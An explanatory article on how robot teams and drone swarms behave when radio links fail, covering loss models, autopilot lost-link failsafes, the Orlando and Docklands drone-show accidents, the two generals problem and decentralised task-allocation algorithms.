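# How robot teams and swarms behave when communications fail

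## What does it mean for a robot team's communications to degrade?

A multi-robot team is a set of robots that share a task and coordinate their actions. Warehouses use such teams to fetch goods, farmers use them in the field, and armed forces fly teams of drones to scout and attack. To coordinate, the robots need information such as positions, maps, intentions and orders, most of which travels by radio. Communications degrade when the links that carry this information lose, delay, limit or corrupt messages, up to complete loss of contact. Early research on robots that explore together assumed that every message arrived. *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025), a survey of that work, identifies limited range and limited bandwidth as the main constraints on real teams and describes fully reliable communication as nearly impossible.

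Six drones searching a valley for a missing walker could be under central or decentralised control. Under central control, a computer beside the operator at the road end collects each drone's position and battery level, divides the valley into strips and assigns one to each drone. Under decentralised control, each drone's own computer chooses a strip using the information it has. A central planner can find the best division of the work because it has all the information in one place. *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Gielis, Shankar and Prorok, 2022) connects the popularity of central control with tasks that need guaranteed performance, such as retrieving items in warehouses. However, central control requires every robot to stay in contact with one computer. Decentralised control avoids that dependence, but *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded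 Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) describes how robots with inconsistent information may claim the same job or do it twice.

A swarm is a multi-robot team, usually a large one, whose group behaviour comes mainly from each robot reacting to its neighbours and surroundings. Two hundred drones in the valley would be a swarm if each kept its distance from the nearest few and moved towards ground that none had covered. Six drones that bargain over strips are also decentralised, but each holds an explicit plan, so it can make errors that a purely reactive drone can't.

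### Three connections that can fail separately

The drones in the valley rely on an operator link, an inter-robot link and satellite navigation. It matters a good deal which of these they have lost.

If only the operator link fails, the drones can still locate themselves and divide the valley among themselves, but the operator cannot send them to the ridge where somebody heard a shout, see the photograph of a red jacket that one drone has just taken, or call off the search. Other drones can sometimes carry the messages. In *MoRoCo* (2025), a framework for several operators who direct one fleet, two robots that meet occasionally can swap maps, but an operator needs an unbroken chain of relays for steady access to a particular robot.

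If only the inter-robot link fails, the operator can still reach every drone. A centrally controlled team may be barely affected, since its orders come from the operator's computer, but a decentralised team loses its means of coordinating. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, illustrate this with warehouse robots clearing the same floor. When each robot broadcasts which package it plans to fetch, they spread out. Without the broadcasts, several head for the same package or block one another's way, though they still share a goal. Karam and colleagues also count watching a teammate as exchanging information, so robots within sight of each other can keep some coordination when the radio fails.

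Satellite navigation is different because the drone only receives signals. If only satellite navigation fails, the drones can still communicate but no longer know their positions precisely, so a drone's report that it has searched the strip east of the stream becomes unreliable. Robots then fall back on cameras and other onboard sensors and, as Gielis and colleagues observe, need dependable inter-robot links to act as a group.

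In practice, these failures are not independent. Lajoie, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments*, drove three ground robots around the Canadian Space Agency's Mars Yard, a field of sand and rock, while the robots mapped it. A ground station sent corrections to the robots' satellite positioning over the same wireless network they used to communicate with each other, so network delays sometimes held up the position fixes too.

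### What goes wrong on a link

The simplest problem is **loss**, when a message never arrives. Radio signals weaken with distance (path loss), and hills, walls and trees block them. Reflections can also reach the receiver out of step with the direct signal and partly cancel it, an effect called fading. Fast relative motion shifts the signal's frequency, and Gielis and colleagues note that many communication technologies fail at high relative velocities. Other transmitters on the same frequency add interference.

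Jamming is deliberate interference. A receiver can pick out a message only while the signal is sufficiently stronger than the background noise, and a jammer raises that noise. Only the noise at the receiver matters, so a jammer close to the drones can block the operator's commands to them while their video still reaches the operator, whose antenna is kilometres away. Satellite navigation is especially easy to jam because its signals are so faint by the time they reach the ground.

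**Delay** can occur without any data loss. *AQUILA* (2025), which presents a communication system for long-range drones, describes field tests in which a fixed-wing drone spiralled up to 500 metres while using a cellular link. Packet loss stayed at 0% because the cellular hardware kept resending any packets (small units of data) that failed to get through. The worsening signal instead caused spikes in delay, which an operator watching only packet loss would have missed.

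Shared channels also cause delay because robots must wait their turn to transmit, and relays cause delay because messages queue there. The software that repairs losses can add to the delay. Many protocols deliver packets in order, so one missing packet holds back all the later ones until the sender learns of the loss and resends it. Zaher, Solovey and Cohen (2026), in *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a car that pulls out to overtake a truck and must receive messages from an oncoming car in time to abort. With ordinary resending, the warning arrived in time in about 60% of runs. The figure was about 80% with a protocol that sends coded mixtures of packets in advance, so that the receiver can rebuild a missing packet from any sufficient number of the others. Zaher and colleagues distinguish urgency, where a message is useless after a deadline, from freshness, where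 a message arrives but describes a world that has since changed. Researchers measure freshness by the age of information, which is the time since the newest report a robot holds was generated.

**Low bandwidth** means that a link works but cannot carry everything the robots want to send. On the Mars Yard, Lajoie and colleagues measured 5 to 20 megabits per second between connected robots, with delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds. They then ran the mapping software on the recorded data and compared the bandwidth it needed with what the network could have carried. The network had enough capacity at first, but as the robots' maps grew and overlapped, the software found more places to compare, and demand exceeded capacity even though the link had not worsened. Bandwidth can also vary without an obvious cause. In the flight tests for *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked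 Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026), throughput varied strongly, both between drones and between drone and ground, although the drones were hovering and transmitter and receiver were only 30 metres apart.

A **partition** splits the team into groups that cannot reach each other. Messages may still pass perfectly within each group, so three drones at the head of the valley can agree on a plan that the other three know nothing about. The Mars Yard robots tended to lose contact at about 40 metres, but the researchers had chosen ordinary antennas to make the test hard, and better ones could have reached hundreds of metres. McGann, Potokar and Kaess (2025), in *COSMO-Bench*, reanalysed the measurements and found that distance strongly affected whether two robots could connect, but not how much bandwidth they had once connected. Robots driving apart on that network therefore tended to lose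 the connection fairly abruptly, rather than gradually losing bandwidth. A second kind of radio can maintain contact when the first fails. In *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), a study that combined cellular, mesh and satellite links, the drone flew to where one or more links dropped out while at least one still worked.

**False messages** differ from the other failures because the robot receives something. Random errors seldom produce a believable message because radios normally attach a check value to each packet and discard packets that fail the check. Most corruption therefore turns into loss. A believable false message usually comes from an attacker imitating a teammate or a navigation satellite (spoofing), or from a teammate whose broken sensor makes it report the wrong position over a perfect link. A robot can detect silence with a timer, but it has no test that simple for a believable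 false message.

### Three models of loss, and why the average misleads

Few experimenters have access to a jammer or a valley that blocks radio signals, so they simulate bad links. In a study of task allocation (deciding which robot does which job), Lott and Honary used three models of bad links that recur in this research.

In independent loss, also called Bernoulli loss, each message is lost with a fixed probability p, regardless of whether the previous message arrived.

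In the Gilbert-Elliott model of bursty loss, each link is either in a good state, where messages arrive, or a bad state, where they do not. After each message, the link either stays in its state or switches. The model has two parameters, the average loss p and the correlation ρ between the link's states at consecutive messages.

chance that a bad link stays bad = ρ + (1 − ρ)p

chance that a good link stays good = 1 − (1 − ρ)p

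With ρ = 0 the link has no memory and the coin comes back. Lott and Honary set ρ at 0.8.

If both models lose 40% of messages on average, the next message after a failure fails with probability 0.4 under independent loss and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 under bursty loss. The average length of an outage is 1 divided by the chance that it ends at the next message, which gives 1/0.6 = 1.7 messages under independent loss and 1/0.12 = 8.3 under bursty loss. A drone that reports its position once a second and flies at 15 metres per second would therefore move about 25 metres in an average outage under independent loss and 125 metres under bursty loss.

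Repeating a message is much less effective when losses come in bursts. The probability that three copies sent in a row all fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% under independent loss, and 0.4 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 31% under bursty loss.

| With 40% average loss | Independent | Bursty (ρ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a failure follows a failure | 40% | 88% |
| Average outage | 1.7 messages | 8.3 messages |
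| Average run of deliveries between outages | 2.5 messages | 12.5 messages |
| Three copies in a row all fail | 6.4% | 31% |
| Copies in a row needed to cut failure to about 1% | 5 | 30 |

If the copies are spaced out with nine other messages between one and the next, the bursty link loses all three only 8.6% of the time, but the third copy arrives about twenty messages late. A test report that gives only "40% packet loss" is not enough to tell whether repetition will work, because that also depends on how the losses cluster.

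Under distance-dependent loss, or Rayleigh fading, delivery depends on how far apart the robots are. The model takes the transmitted power, subtracts a path loss that grows with distance, adds a random term for fading, and delivers the message if the result clears a threshold. In Lott and Honary's version, average received power falls to an eighth each time the distance doubles. At the fifth of their eight severity settings, the formula gives a 97% chance of delivery at 5 metres, 78% at 10 and 14% at 20. Moving makes no difference under the other two models, but here a robot can fly back into range, and a team that spreads out to search faster may partition itself.

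All three are easier conditions than a battlefield or a real valley. None includes an opponent who chooses when to jam. Lott and Honary's simulated ground has no obstacles, and the messages that keep their robots from colliding are exempt from loss, which would not be true under jamming. Some models do include terrain. In *CoCoPlan* (2026), a planning system for robot teams, link quality falls with distance and falls further when there are obstacles in between.

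### Preset behaviour, replanning and learned policies

Robots can respond to a bad link in three broad ways. The first is preset behaviour, which people fix before the mission. A familiar example is the lost-link procedure, in which a drone climbs, say, and flies home after the operator link has been silent for a set time. Anyone can read the rule in advance, but the drone will follow it even when going home is a poor idea, such as when it is hovering over the walker.

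Replanning uses a fixed algorithm to compute a new plan during the mission from current information. If one of the six drones stops communicating, the other five might divide the valley again among themselves. *CoCoPlan* includes communication in the plan by giving each robot a time and place at which it must be in contact. The whole team connects then and replans together, much as a central computer would.

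A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions, developed through training, usually in simulation. Designers run the simulated team through many missions, often deliberately discarding messages (message dropout), and keep the policy that scores well. They don't write down what a drone should do after, for example, ten seconds without a message.

The word "adaptive" is confusing because it is applied to many kinds of system and seldom means that the robot learns during the mission. The "adaptive" protocol that Zaher and colleagues tested uses a fixed algorithm to change how much spare data it sends as the link changes. Learned policies are also usually frozen during use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this distinction for aircraft in general in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. "Learned AI" is static once in operation, so engineers can test the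 exact version that will fly, while "learning AI" keeps changing in service. The FAA treats learning AI as a subject for continuing research, because nobody can check each new version before it acts. A frozen policy can still respond to a lost link, just as a chess program answers each move without learning from the game. But if the jamming is unlike anything in its training, the policy can't be revised until engineers retrain it and load a new version.

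## What do robots do when they follow a preset rule for a lost link?

Suppose one of the six drones searching the valley flies behind a ridge and loses contact with the operator. It then does whatever somebody chose before take-off. On many small drones, that choice is made through a few settings in the autopilot, the onboard software that keeps the aircraft stable and flies its route. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* list those settings for two open-source autopilots. Both projects call a preset response to a fault a failsafe, and the lost-link procedure is one of several failsafes.

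### From silence to action

The ground station regularly sends the drone a heartbeat, a short message that only shows that the link works. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the drone. On ArduPilot's multicopters, the timer runs out by default after 5 seconds without a heartbeat. It runs out in the same way whether the operator switched off the ground station, the drone flew out of range, a radio lost power, a cable came loose or someone jammed the signal.

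A shorter timer limits how far a drone flies before it reacts to a lost link, but a longer one gives the link time to recover by itself, as bad links often do. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 75 metres during a 5-second timer. Lott and Honary modelled a bursty link with an average loss of 40%. If a ground station sends one heartbeat a second over that link, about 60% of outages last for five heartbeats or more and would start the lost-link procedure. If heartbeats were lost independently at the same average rate, only about 3% of outages would last that long. A 15-second timer reduces the bursty figure to 17%, but the drone then flies 225 metres before it reacts.

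The link to the pilot's hand-held transmitter has a separate timer, often a much shorter one. COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, a guide to the company's Clover drone, recommends half a second. According to PX4, the timer is short because the drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timer runs out. If the pilot was steering towards a tree and about to turn away, the drone continues towards the tree. A few seconds without a signal matter less when the drone is following a stored route.

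Heartbeats from the ground test only one direction of the link. If a jammer near the operator blocks the drone's video, the heartbeats may still reach the drone and keep its timer from running out. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, which covers fixed-wing aircraft, describes an optional setting that makes the autopilot also treat the link as lost when the telemetry radio reports that the ground has stopped receiving the aircraft's signal.

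When the timer runs out, most of PX4's failsafes make the drone hover, or circle if it has fixed wings, for a set number of seconds before the final action. In that time the link may recover, or the operator may take over through another radio by switching the flight mode. ArduPilot's planes have two timers for a lost transmitter. After a short loss the plane circles, partly because turning changes the direction its antenna points and may bring the signal back. After a longer loss it flies home.

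The operator chooses the final action in advance, and each choice is safe only under certain conditions.

| Preset action | What the drone does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers or circles | The battery lasts, and the wind is within the drone's limits |
| Return | Climbs to a set height if necessary and flies to the launch point | The drone knows its position, and nothing is in the way |
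| Retrace | Flies back along its outward route | The route is still clear |
| Land | Descends where it is | The ground below is free of people, water and traffic |
| Continue | Flies the rest of its stored mission | The mission still makes sense |
| End the flight | Stops its motors, and may release a parachute | Nobody is underneath |

One preset action can also replace another. An ArduPilot multicopter that should return but has no usable satellite position lands instead. When several failsafes trigger together in PX4, it takes the most severe action. If an operator chooses "return" for a lost transmitter and "land" for a lost ground station, a drone that loses both will land. Jamming often affects several links at once, so it can make a drone land away from home even though its operator set it to return when it lost the transmitter.

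Ending the flight is the only option that can't be reversed. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* lists loss of the ground station among five kinds of event that its termination system handles, and warns that there is no recovery once termination starts. ArduPilot's *rover failsafes* offer similar options, but holding position is easier for a ground robot because it can stop and stay there without lift or much battery power.

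An ArduPilot multicopter stays in its failsafe mode after contact returns, until the operator selects another mode. A drone that was hovering over the walker when the link dropped therefore keeps flying home after it reconnects. ArduPilot's planes go back to what they were doing after a short loss but not after a long one. PX4 treats satellite-navigation failures in the same way. The mission resumes if the fault clears during the initial hover, but a return that has begun continues. Continuing home may be wasteful, but a drone that turned round at every reconnection could fly back and forth across the edge of radio range until its battery ran low.

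### What aviation rules ask for

In Australia, nobody may fly more than one drone at a time without approval from the Civil Aviation Safety Authority. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* lists conditions from one such approval, given to a drone show company. One condition was that the drones have "appropriate failsafe functionality" for a lost data link. This requires a preset behaviour but doesn't specify the action or the timer, so most of the decisions in the table stay with the operator and the manufacturer.

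Other rules limit where a drone may end up. Many countries approve complex flights under a risk-assessment framework called SORA, which divides the airspace around a flight into nested volumes. Version 2.0 of PX4 copies the idea with two geofences, which are virtual boundaries stored on the drone. Crossing the inner one makes the drone hold or return, and crossing the outer one starts an emergency procedure that typically ends the flight. The drone needs room to stop between them, so PX4's minimum gap for a multicopter is v²/2a, where v is its top speed and a its braking deceleration. At 15 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared, that is 22.5 metres, before any allowance for a tailwind or an error in the drone's position.

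### When a whole team loses contact

Lost-link procedures were designed for single aircraft, and their settings still don't account for the rest of a team. PX4 has a failsafe that responds to position reports from nearby aircraft, but none that responds when a teammate stops transmitting.

Suppose all six drones in the valley have the same rule for a lost link, which is to return to the launch point at the same height and at 10 metres per second. Two of them are already at that height and on the same straight line from the launch point, one 600 metres out and the other 400. If both lose the link together, they fly home 200 metres apart. But if the ridge cuts off the farther drone 20 seconds before the nearer one, the farther drone flies 200 metres and meets the nearer one just as it starts to move, even though both have followed the rule correctly.

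A small team can avoid collisions on the return flight by giving each drone its own height. Six drones at intervals of 10 metres need 50 metres of height. Five hundred drones only 1.5 metres apart would need almost 750 metres, but the Australian approval capped flights at 120 metres. Separate return heights also don't protect drones while they climb or descend through each other's heights.

Drones that return one at a time may run out of flight time while they wait. If 500 drones set off 5 seconds apart, the last leaves after about 42 minutes, but the Damoda drones in the ATSB report could hover for at most 26 minutes. The ATSB notes that their pilots used the return command only on individual drones or small groups, because recalling all of them at once would probably cause collisions.

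Holding position is often a better first response for a group, since the drones are presumably not touching when the rule takes effect. They can hold only as long as their batteries last. PX4 has a version of this response meant for cases such as one ground station with several drones. If a drone loses its stick signal in manual flight, it hovers without raising an alarm, and a drone already flying an automatic route continues along it. The operator can then switch manual control from one drone to the next without setting off repeated warnings. A team might also agree in advance on a place to meet.

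### Drone shows, where the whole flight is preset

Before take-off, the designers of a drone show set each drone's position for every moment of the flight. In the Damoda system, as the ATSB describes it, one program produces the flight paths, and the ground station loads each drone with its own list of timed waypoints and light colours. The drones then fly their lists independently, sometimes about 1.5 metres apart. They have no sensors for avoiding each other, so they avoid collisions only by being in the right place at the right time.

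The 500 drones behave more like separate aircraft on compatible schedules than like a swarm. Investigators and show companies call them a swarm, but the drones do not react to their neighbours, as members of a swarm usually do.

A drone that carries its whole route could in principle finish a show without hearing from the pilot, but it still needs position corrections from the ground. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which is more than the distance between the drones. The show's network, like the one on the Mars Yard, carries corrections that reduce the error to centimetres. A long network failure would therefore threaten the drones' positioning as well as the pilot's control.

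### Orlando, December 2024

On the evening of 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, with 500 drones weighing about a kilogram each. Drones collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes what went wrong at the drone show. Shortly before the start, about five drones did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before the start, rebooted the fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. At take-off, the layers of drones rose unevenly, and some drones collided and fell as they moved to form their first picture. The NTSB found that nobody had sent the launch file containing the final flight paths.

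The final report came out in September 2026 and focused on where the crew had placed the show. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local news account of the report, the centre point in the software was about 5 metres off, so the system assigned drones to the wrong paths. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators. An error of 7 degrees shifts a point 150 metres from the pivot by that distance.

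FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that struck a boy was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and came down after an impact. It reached 106 kilometres per hour and was still moving at about 72 kilometres per hour when it hit the boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The pilot lost control of 43 drones in all.

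The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. WDBO reports that the company had no formal process for a second person to check such settings. Lost communication did not cause this configuration error, but network trouble before take-off may have contributed by taking up the crew's time. The pilot told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident.

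When drones began falling, the pilot had to decide whether to stop the rest. Pausing the show would have taken several steps and left drones to recover in mid-air from crossing flight paths, so the pilot judged it safer to let the show continue. The timetable was still the remaining drones' best protection against collision, and they finished the show and landed without further trouble.

### Docklands, July 2023

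Wind was the problem at Docklands in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. The Damoda drones had a wind limit of 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 metres per second at ground level, and the pilot knew the wind was probably stronger higher up. The ATSB reconstructed what happened next from a recording of the pilot's screen.

The drones took off shortly after 18:30, and within seconds the wind was above their limit. Fifteen seconds after the first drone left the ground, 45 were reporting errors that meant they were out of position. Another 78 did so over the next 30 seconds. The programmed sequence had no check to stop it at this point, so at 18:31:11 the drones moved out over the harbour on schedule, into wind more than twice their limit.

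Thirty-seven seconds later, the pilot ordered them to hold position. A first attempt had failed because the pilot had not selected which drones to command. One drone flew away from the group, and the copilot took manual control of it and shut off its motors. Most of the others could not hold position. The manufacturer found that drones had been at full throttle and tilted by as much as 53 degrees against the wind. At that angle, only about 60% of a drone's thrust points upwards. Many sank towards the harbour while the pilot's screen still showed them in hold mode.

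Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50 the ground station lost contact with almost 400 drones. When they disappeared from the screen, some were holding position, some were trying to return and some were landing where they were. Seven that stayed in contact were still trying to perform the show. Of the 500 drones, 427 ended up in the water, and divers recovered 236.

The ATSB attributes the accident to the wind and to the decision to launch in it. The loss of contact came nearly two minutes after the first errors, so it could not have caused them. The pilot's software displayed the wind speed throughout, but the pilot did not know about the display, and it gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit.

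Nobody appears to have been hurt, though the safety margin was smaller than the crew intended. The company planned an exclusion zone, kept clear of people, that would contain a runaway drone in wind up to the limit of 8 metres per second. This required 70 metres at the greatest permitted height. The actual zone was between 47 and 54 metres, and the ATSB calculated that twice the permitted wind would have required more than 100. A jetty open to the public was 62 metres from the show area. The flight plan and the exclusion zone both wrongly assumed that the wind would stay within the limit.

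Neither accident began with a lost link. They provide evidence about preloaded flight paths and responses such as "hold", but not about how often a timer sends a drone the wrong way.

### How much to trust a preset rule

People can read a preset rule before the mission and test it with little effort. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes a bench test with the propellers off, in which the tester arms the motors, raises the throttle to the middle and switches off the transmitter. The autopilot should change to "return" if it has a satellite position and to "land" if it has none. The tester then switches the transmitter back on and practises retaking control. PX4 offers a simulator of its failsafe logic for testing combinations of faults.

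Predictability also helps people who have no connection to the drone. If an air traffic controller knows how high a drone that has lost its link will climb and what route it will fly home, the controller can keep other aircraft away from that height and route. If the drone computed a new route from its sensor data, the controller would have to wait and watch where it went. A written rule also helps regulators, who can inspect it before they approve a flight.

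But a bench test shows only that the response starts. Whether landing is a good idea depends on what is under the drone that day, which the person who chose the setting had to guess. According to ArduPilot, its plane failsafe covers little. Among other things, it will not detect a motor failure or an aircraft about to hit the ground. Even a hazard the designers foresaw may go unguarded. PX4 has a failsafe for high wind, but the default action is to do nothing.

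Rules that are sensible separately can also conflict. ArduPilot warns of one such case in aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings. Some owners program the radio receiver to send a stored flight-mode command when it loses the transmitter, which hides the loss from the autopilot. If the aircraft is far away and low on battery, it begins an emergency landing. As it descends, it drops out of the transmitter's range, and the receiver sends the stored command, which cancels the landing and causes a crash. Rules can also be inconsistent. If an owner mistypes an ArduPilot multicopter's ground-station failsafe setting as 99, the aircraft returns when it loses contact with the ground station. The same mistake in the transmitter failsafe setting makes it land instead, according to ArduPilot's separate page on that failsafe.

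Anyone who knows that a drone returns home after 5 seconds without a signal can use a jammer to send it home. The owner can prevent this by choosing "continue the mission", but then nobody can correct the drone as it flies on, which is much more serious if the mission is a list of targets.

After the two accidents, the operators mostly added people and checks. At Docklands, the company introduced test flights to measure the wind, several points during the launch where the crew can stop, and a second approved pilot. FOX 35 Orlando reports that Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent verification and locked settings. These changes are sensible for a show, where the crew stands beside the drones until take-off and can usually reach them afterwards. They would do little for the drone behind the ridge if the walker or the other five drones had moved, or the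 weather had changed, since its operator chose the rule.

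## How do robots divide the work when messages go missing?

When one of the six drones loses its link and flies home, the other five must decide which of them will search its strip of the valley. A decentralised team does this by exchanging messages, some of which will not arrive. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no procedure can make every drone certain of the outcome when messages can be lost.

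### The coordinated attack problem

The proof usually comes with a story that the computer scientist Jim Gray told in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

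General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know this, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. B knows that A won't attack without the acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether it arrived. A could acknowledge it in turn, but then A wouldn't know whether that second acknowledgement had reached B.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove that sending more messages cannot guarantee a joint attack by two generals, even when every message happens to arrive. Suppose a procedure guaranteed a joint attack, and take the case in which it succeeds with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must arrive, or general B would never learn of the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the procedure guarantees that nobody attacks alone, the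 other general must attack even if that message is lost. The procedure therefore also succeeds with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest.

The generals lack common knowledge of the plan. To have it, both must know the plan, both must know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general result that if delivery is not guaranteed, messages can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't be common knowledge without them.

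Two drones carrying a medical pack on ropes between them face the two generals' problem if the pack falls when only one of them lifts. Over a lossy link, no protocol can let them lift and also guarantee that neither ever lifts alone. A protocol can make such accidents rare if drone A always lifts at the time it has announced and repeats the announcement so often that drone B seldom misses every copy. The crew could also load the lifting time into both drones before take-off. Halpern and Moses count information that processors hold before they join a system as one source of common knowledge. Drone shows depend on data loaded before launch, although in Orlando two of the 500 drones missed an update before they took off.

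Mistakes in dividing work usually do less harm than mistakes in a joint attack. If two drones search the same strip, the team loses time and battery charge (the consequences can be worse if two armed drones choose the same target). Designers of allocation methods can therefore accept agreement that is likely but not guaranteed, and errors that the robots can correct later.

### Auctions without an auctioneer

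Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two algorithms in which robots bid for jobs and no central computer runs the sale. The simpler one, the consensus-based auction algorithm (CBAA), gives each robot one job at a time. Every robot keeps a table of the best bid it has received for each target and the robot that made it. In the version that Lott and Honary tested, the auction has four steps:

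1. The robot computes a bid for every open target. A shorter distance makes a higher bid. It picks the best target on which it can beat the bid in its table, and enters itself as the winner.
2. It broadcasts the entries that have changed. Other robots can pass these on, so a bid may reach a robot that is out of the bidder's range.
3. A robot that receives an entry keeps whichever bid is higher, and a fixed rule breaks ties.
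4. A robot that finds a higher bid on its own target releases the target and bids again on what is left.

If enough messages arrive, all the tables end up the same and each target has one winner.

A robot that plans only one job ahead may pass close to a second target and have to come back for it later. The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) lets each robot bid for an ordered list of jobs, called a bundle. The robot adds the job that best suits its route, then the next best, until the bundle is full. Later bids depend on earlier ones. For example, a bridge may be a short detour only for a robot that is already going to a hut nearby. If a higher bidder wins the hut, the robot releases it and every job it added afterwards, then rebuilds the bundle. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) reports that CBBA always achieves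 at least half of the best possible score and reached about 93% of it in tests.

CBBA robots compare their tables in synchronised rounds, which Johnson and colleagues found hard to arrange on a real network. Long rounds left robots idle, while short ones ended before some robots had reported. The researchers also considered making every robot wait for all the others, but could not see how that would work when robots dropped out of contact. Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each robot bid and compare on its own schedule. Every bid carries a timestamp, so a robot can tell a new claim from an old one that arrived late. A set of rules determines whether the robot updates, keeps or clears its own entry, and whether it broadcasts anything in response.

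### Two drones, a hut and a bridge

The effect of a lost message is easiest to follow with two drones and two targets. The targets are a bridge at the start of a straight track and a hut 800 metres along it. Drone A is above the 500-metre mark and drone B is above the 1,000-metre mark, and both fly at 10 metres per second. The hut is the nearer target for both, 300 metres from A and 200 metres from B. If the drones receive each other's bids, B wins the hut and A takes the bridge.

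Suppose B's bid never reaches A. Each drone then lists itself in its own table as the winner of the hut, so both fly there and neither goes to the bridge. After 20 seconds B arrives and reports the hut done. If A receives the report, it turns round 100 metres short of the hut and flies 700 metres back to the bridge.

If the report is lost too, A flies on to the hut, which B has already visited. By then B has found no other bid for the bridge, so B has set off there. If the link recovers as A reaches the hut, A finds that B is closer to the bridge and leaves the bridge to B. If A never receives anything, it also flies to the bridge, and both drones visit both targets.

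| What A misses | A flies | B flies | Both targets visited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 m | 200 m | 50 s |
| B's bid | 900 m | 200 m | 90 s |
| B's bid and its report from the hut | 300 m | 1,000 m | 100 s |
| Everything from B | 1,100 m | 1,000 m | 100 s |

Under ACBBA's rules, B would respond to A's claim on the hut by repeating its own higher bid with a new timestamp. A single lost message would then do little damage, but a burst of losses could include the repeated bids too.

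The opposite error is an unassigned target, which can happen when each robot's table lists the other as the winner. Under ACBBA's rule for this case, if A's table lists the sender of a message as the winner of the bridge but the message lists A, then A clears the entry and broadcasts an empty bid so that the auction can restart. The rule helps only if the message arrives. Lott and Honary note that earlier simulations of ACBBA on lossy networks, by Rantanen and colleagues in 2018 and 2019, produced both duplicate and unassigned tasks.

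An ACBBA robot also has to judge when the bidding is over. When Johnson and colleagues released 35 tasks to eight software agents at once, the messages peaked within 10 milliseconds and had almost stopped after a tenth of a second. They therefore let a robot treat its bundle as settled once a set time has passed without relevant news. This is sensible on a good network, but if jamming blocks all messages, a robot following the same rule would treat the auction as finished when it had hardly begun. Johnson and colleagues warn that the right waiting time may differ under other communication constraints.

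### When every robot computes the whole plan

Robots can avoid much of this bargaining through implicit coordination, in which each one works out the entire team's assignment and carries out its own part. On the track there are only two ways to give each drone one target. Sending A to the bridge and B to the hut takes a total of 700 metres of flying, and the reverse takes 1,300. If both drones have the same position data and run the same calculation, both choose the first plan without exchanging bids.

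The method fails when the drones are working from different positions. Suppose A's newest report of B is a minute old and places B at the 400-metre mark, 600 metres from where it is now. A then calculates that the best plan is to take the hut itself and leave the bridge to B, for a total of 700 metres instead of 900. B has the correct positions and also takes the hut. Neither drone goes to the bridge, even though both calculated correctly and no bid was lost.

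*Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm for Task Allocation of Multi-Agent Systems* (Samiei and Sun, 2023) presents DMCHBA, which uses the Hungarian method, a standard way to find the best one-to-one matching between two lists. DMCHBA copies each robot so that it can take several jobs. For four robots and ten targets, it uses three copies of each robot and adds two dummy tasks to make the lists equal. Each robot solves the same matching problem, collects the targets assigned to its own copies and puts them in order. Samiei and Sun report that DMCHBA found better assignments than CBBA and ran faster across 1,000 simulations. The robots send no bids or claims, so during a mission they depend on ordinary reports of one another's positions.

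The hybrid information and plan consensus (HIPC) algorithm guards against bad predictions. Each robot plans for itself and for the teammates whose behaviour it can predict, keeps its own part of the plan, and then exchanges claims much as in an auction. It also compares the routes its teammates announce with the ones it predicted. If a teammate repeatedly departs from the prediction, the robot temporarily stops planning for it but still respects its claims. In the example above, A would discover its mistake if it received an announcement from B.

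### Six algorithms in the same test

The September 2026 benchmark by Lott and Honary compared CBAA, ACBBA, HIPC and DMCHBA with the performance impact algorithm (PI) and the decentralised genetic algorithm (DGA). In PI, a robot claims the targets that add least to its route, and if it loses one, it keeps the rest of its list. In DGA, each robot stores a collection of plans for the whole team and repeatedly combines and alters them, keeping the best.

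In the main experiment, four robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. Lott and Honary generated 500 layouts and ran each one under 25 communication conditions: perfect delivery, and eight severities each of independent, bursty and distance-dependent message loss. Some algorithms were run with more than one setting, which brought the total to 112,500 simulations. The two main measures were the longest route any robot travelled, which largely determines when the mission ends, and the total distance the team travelled.

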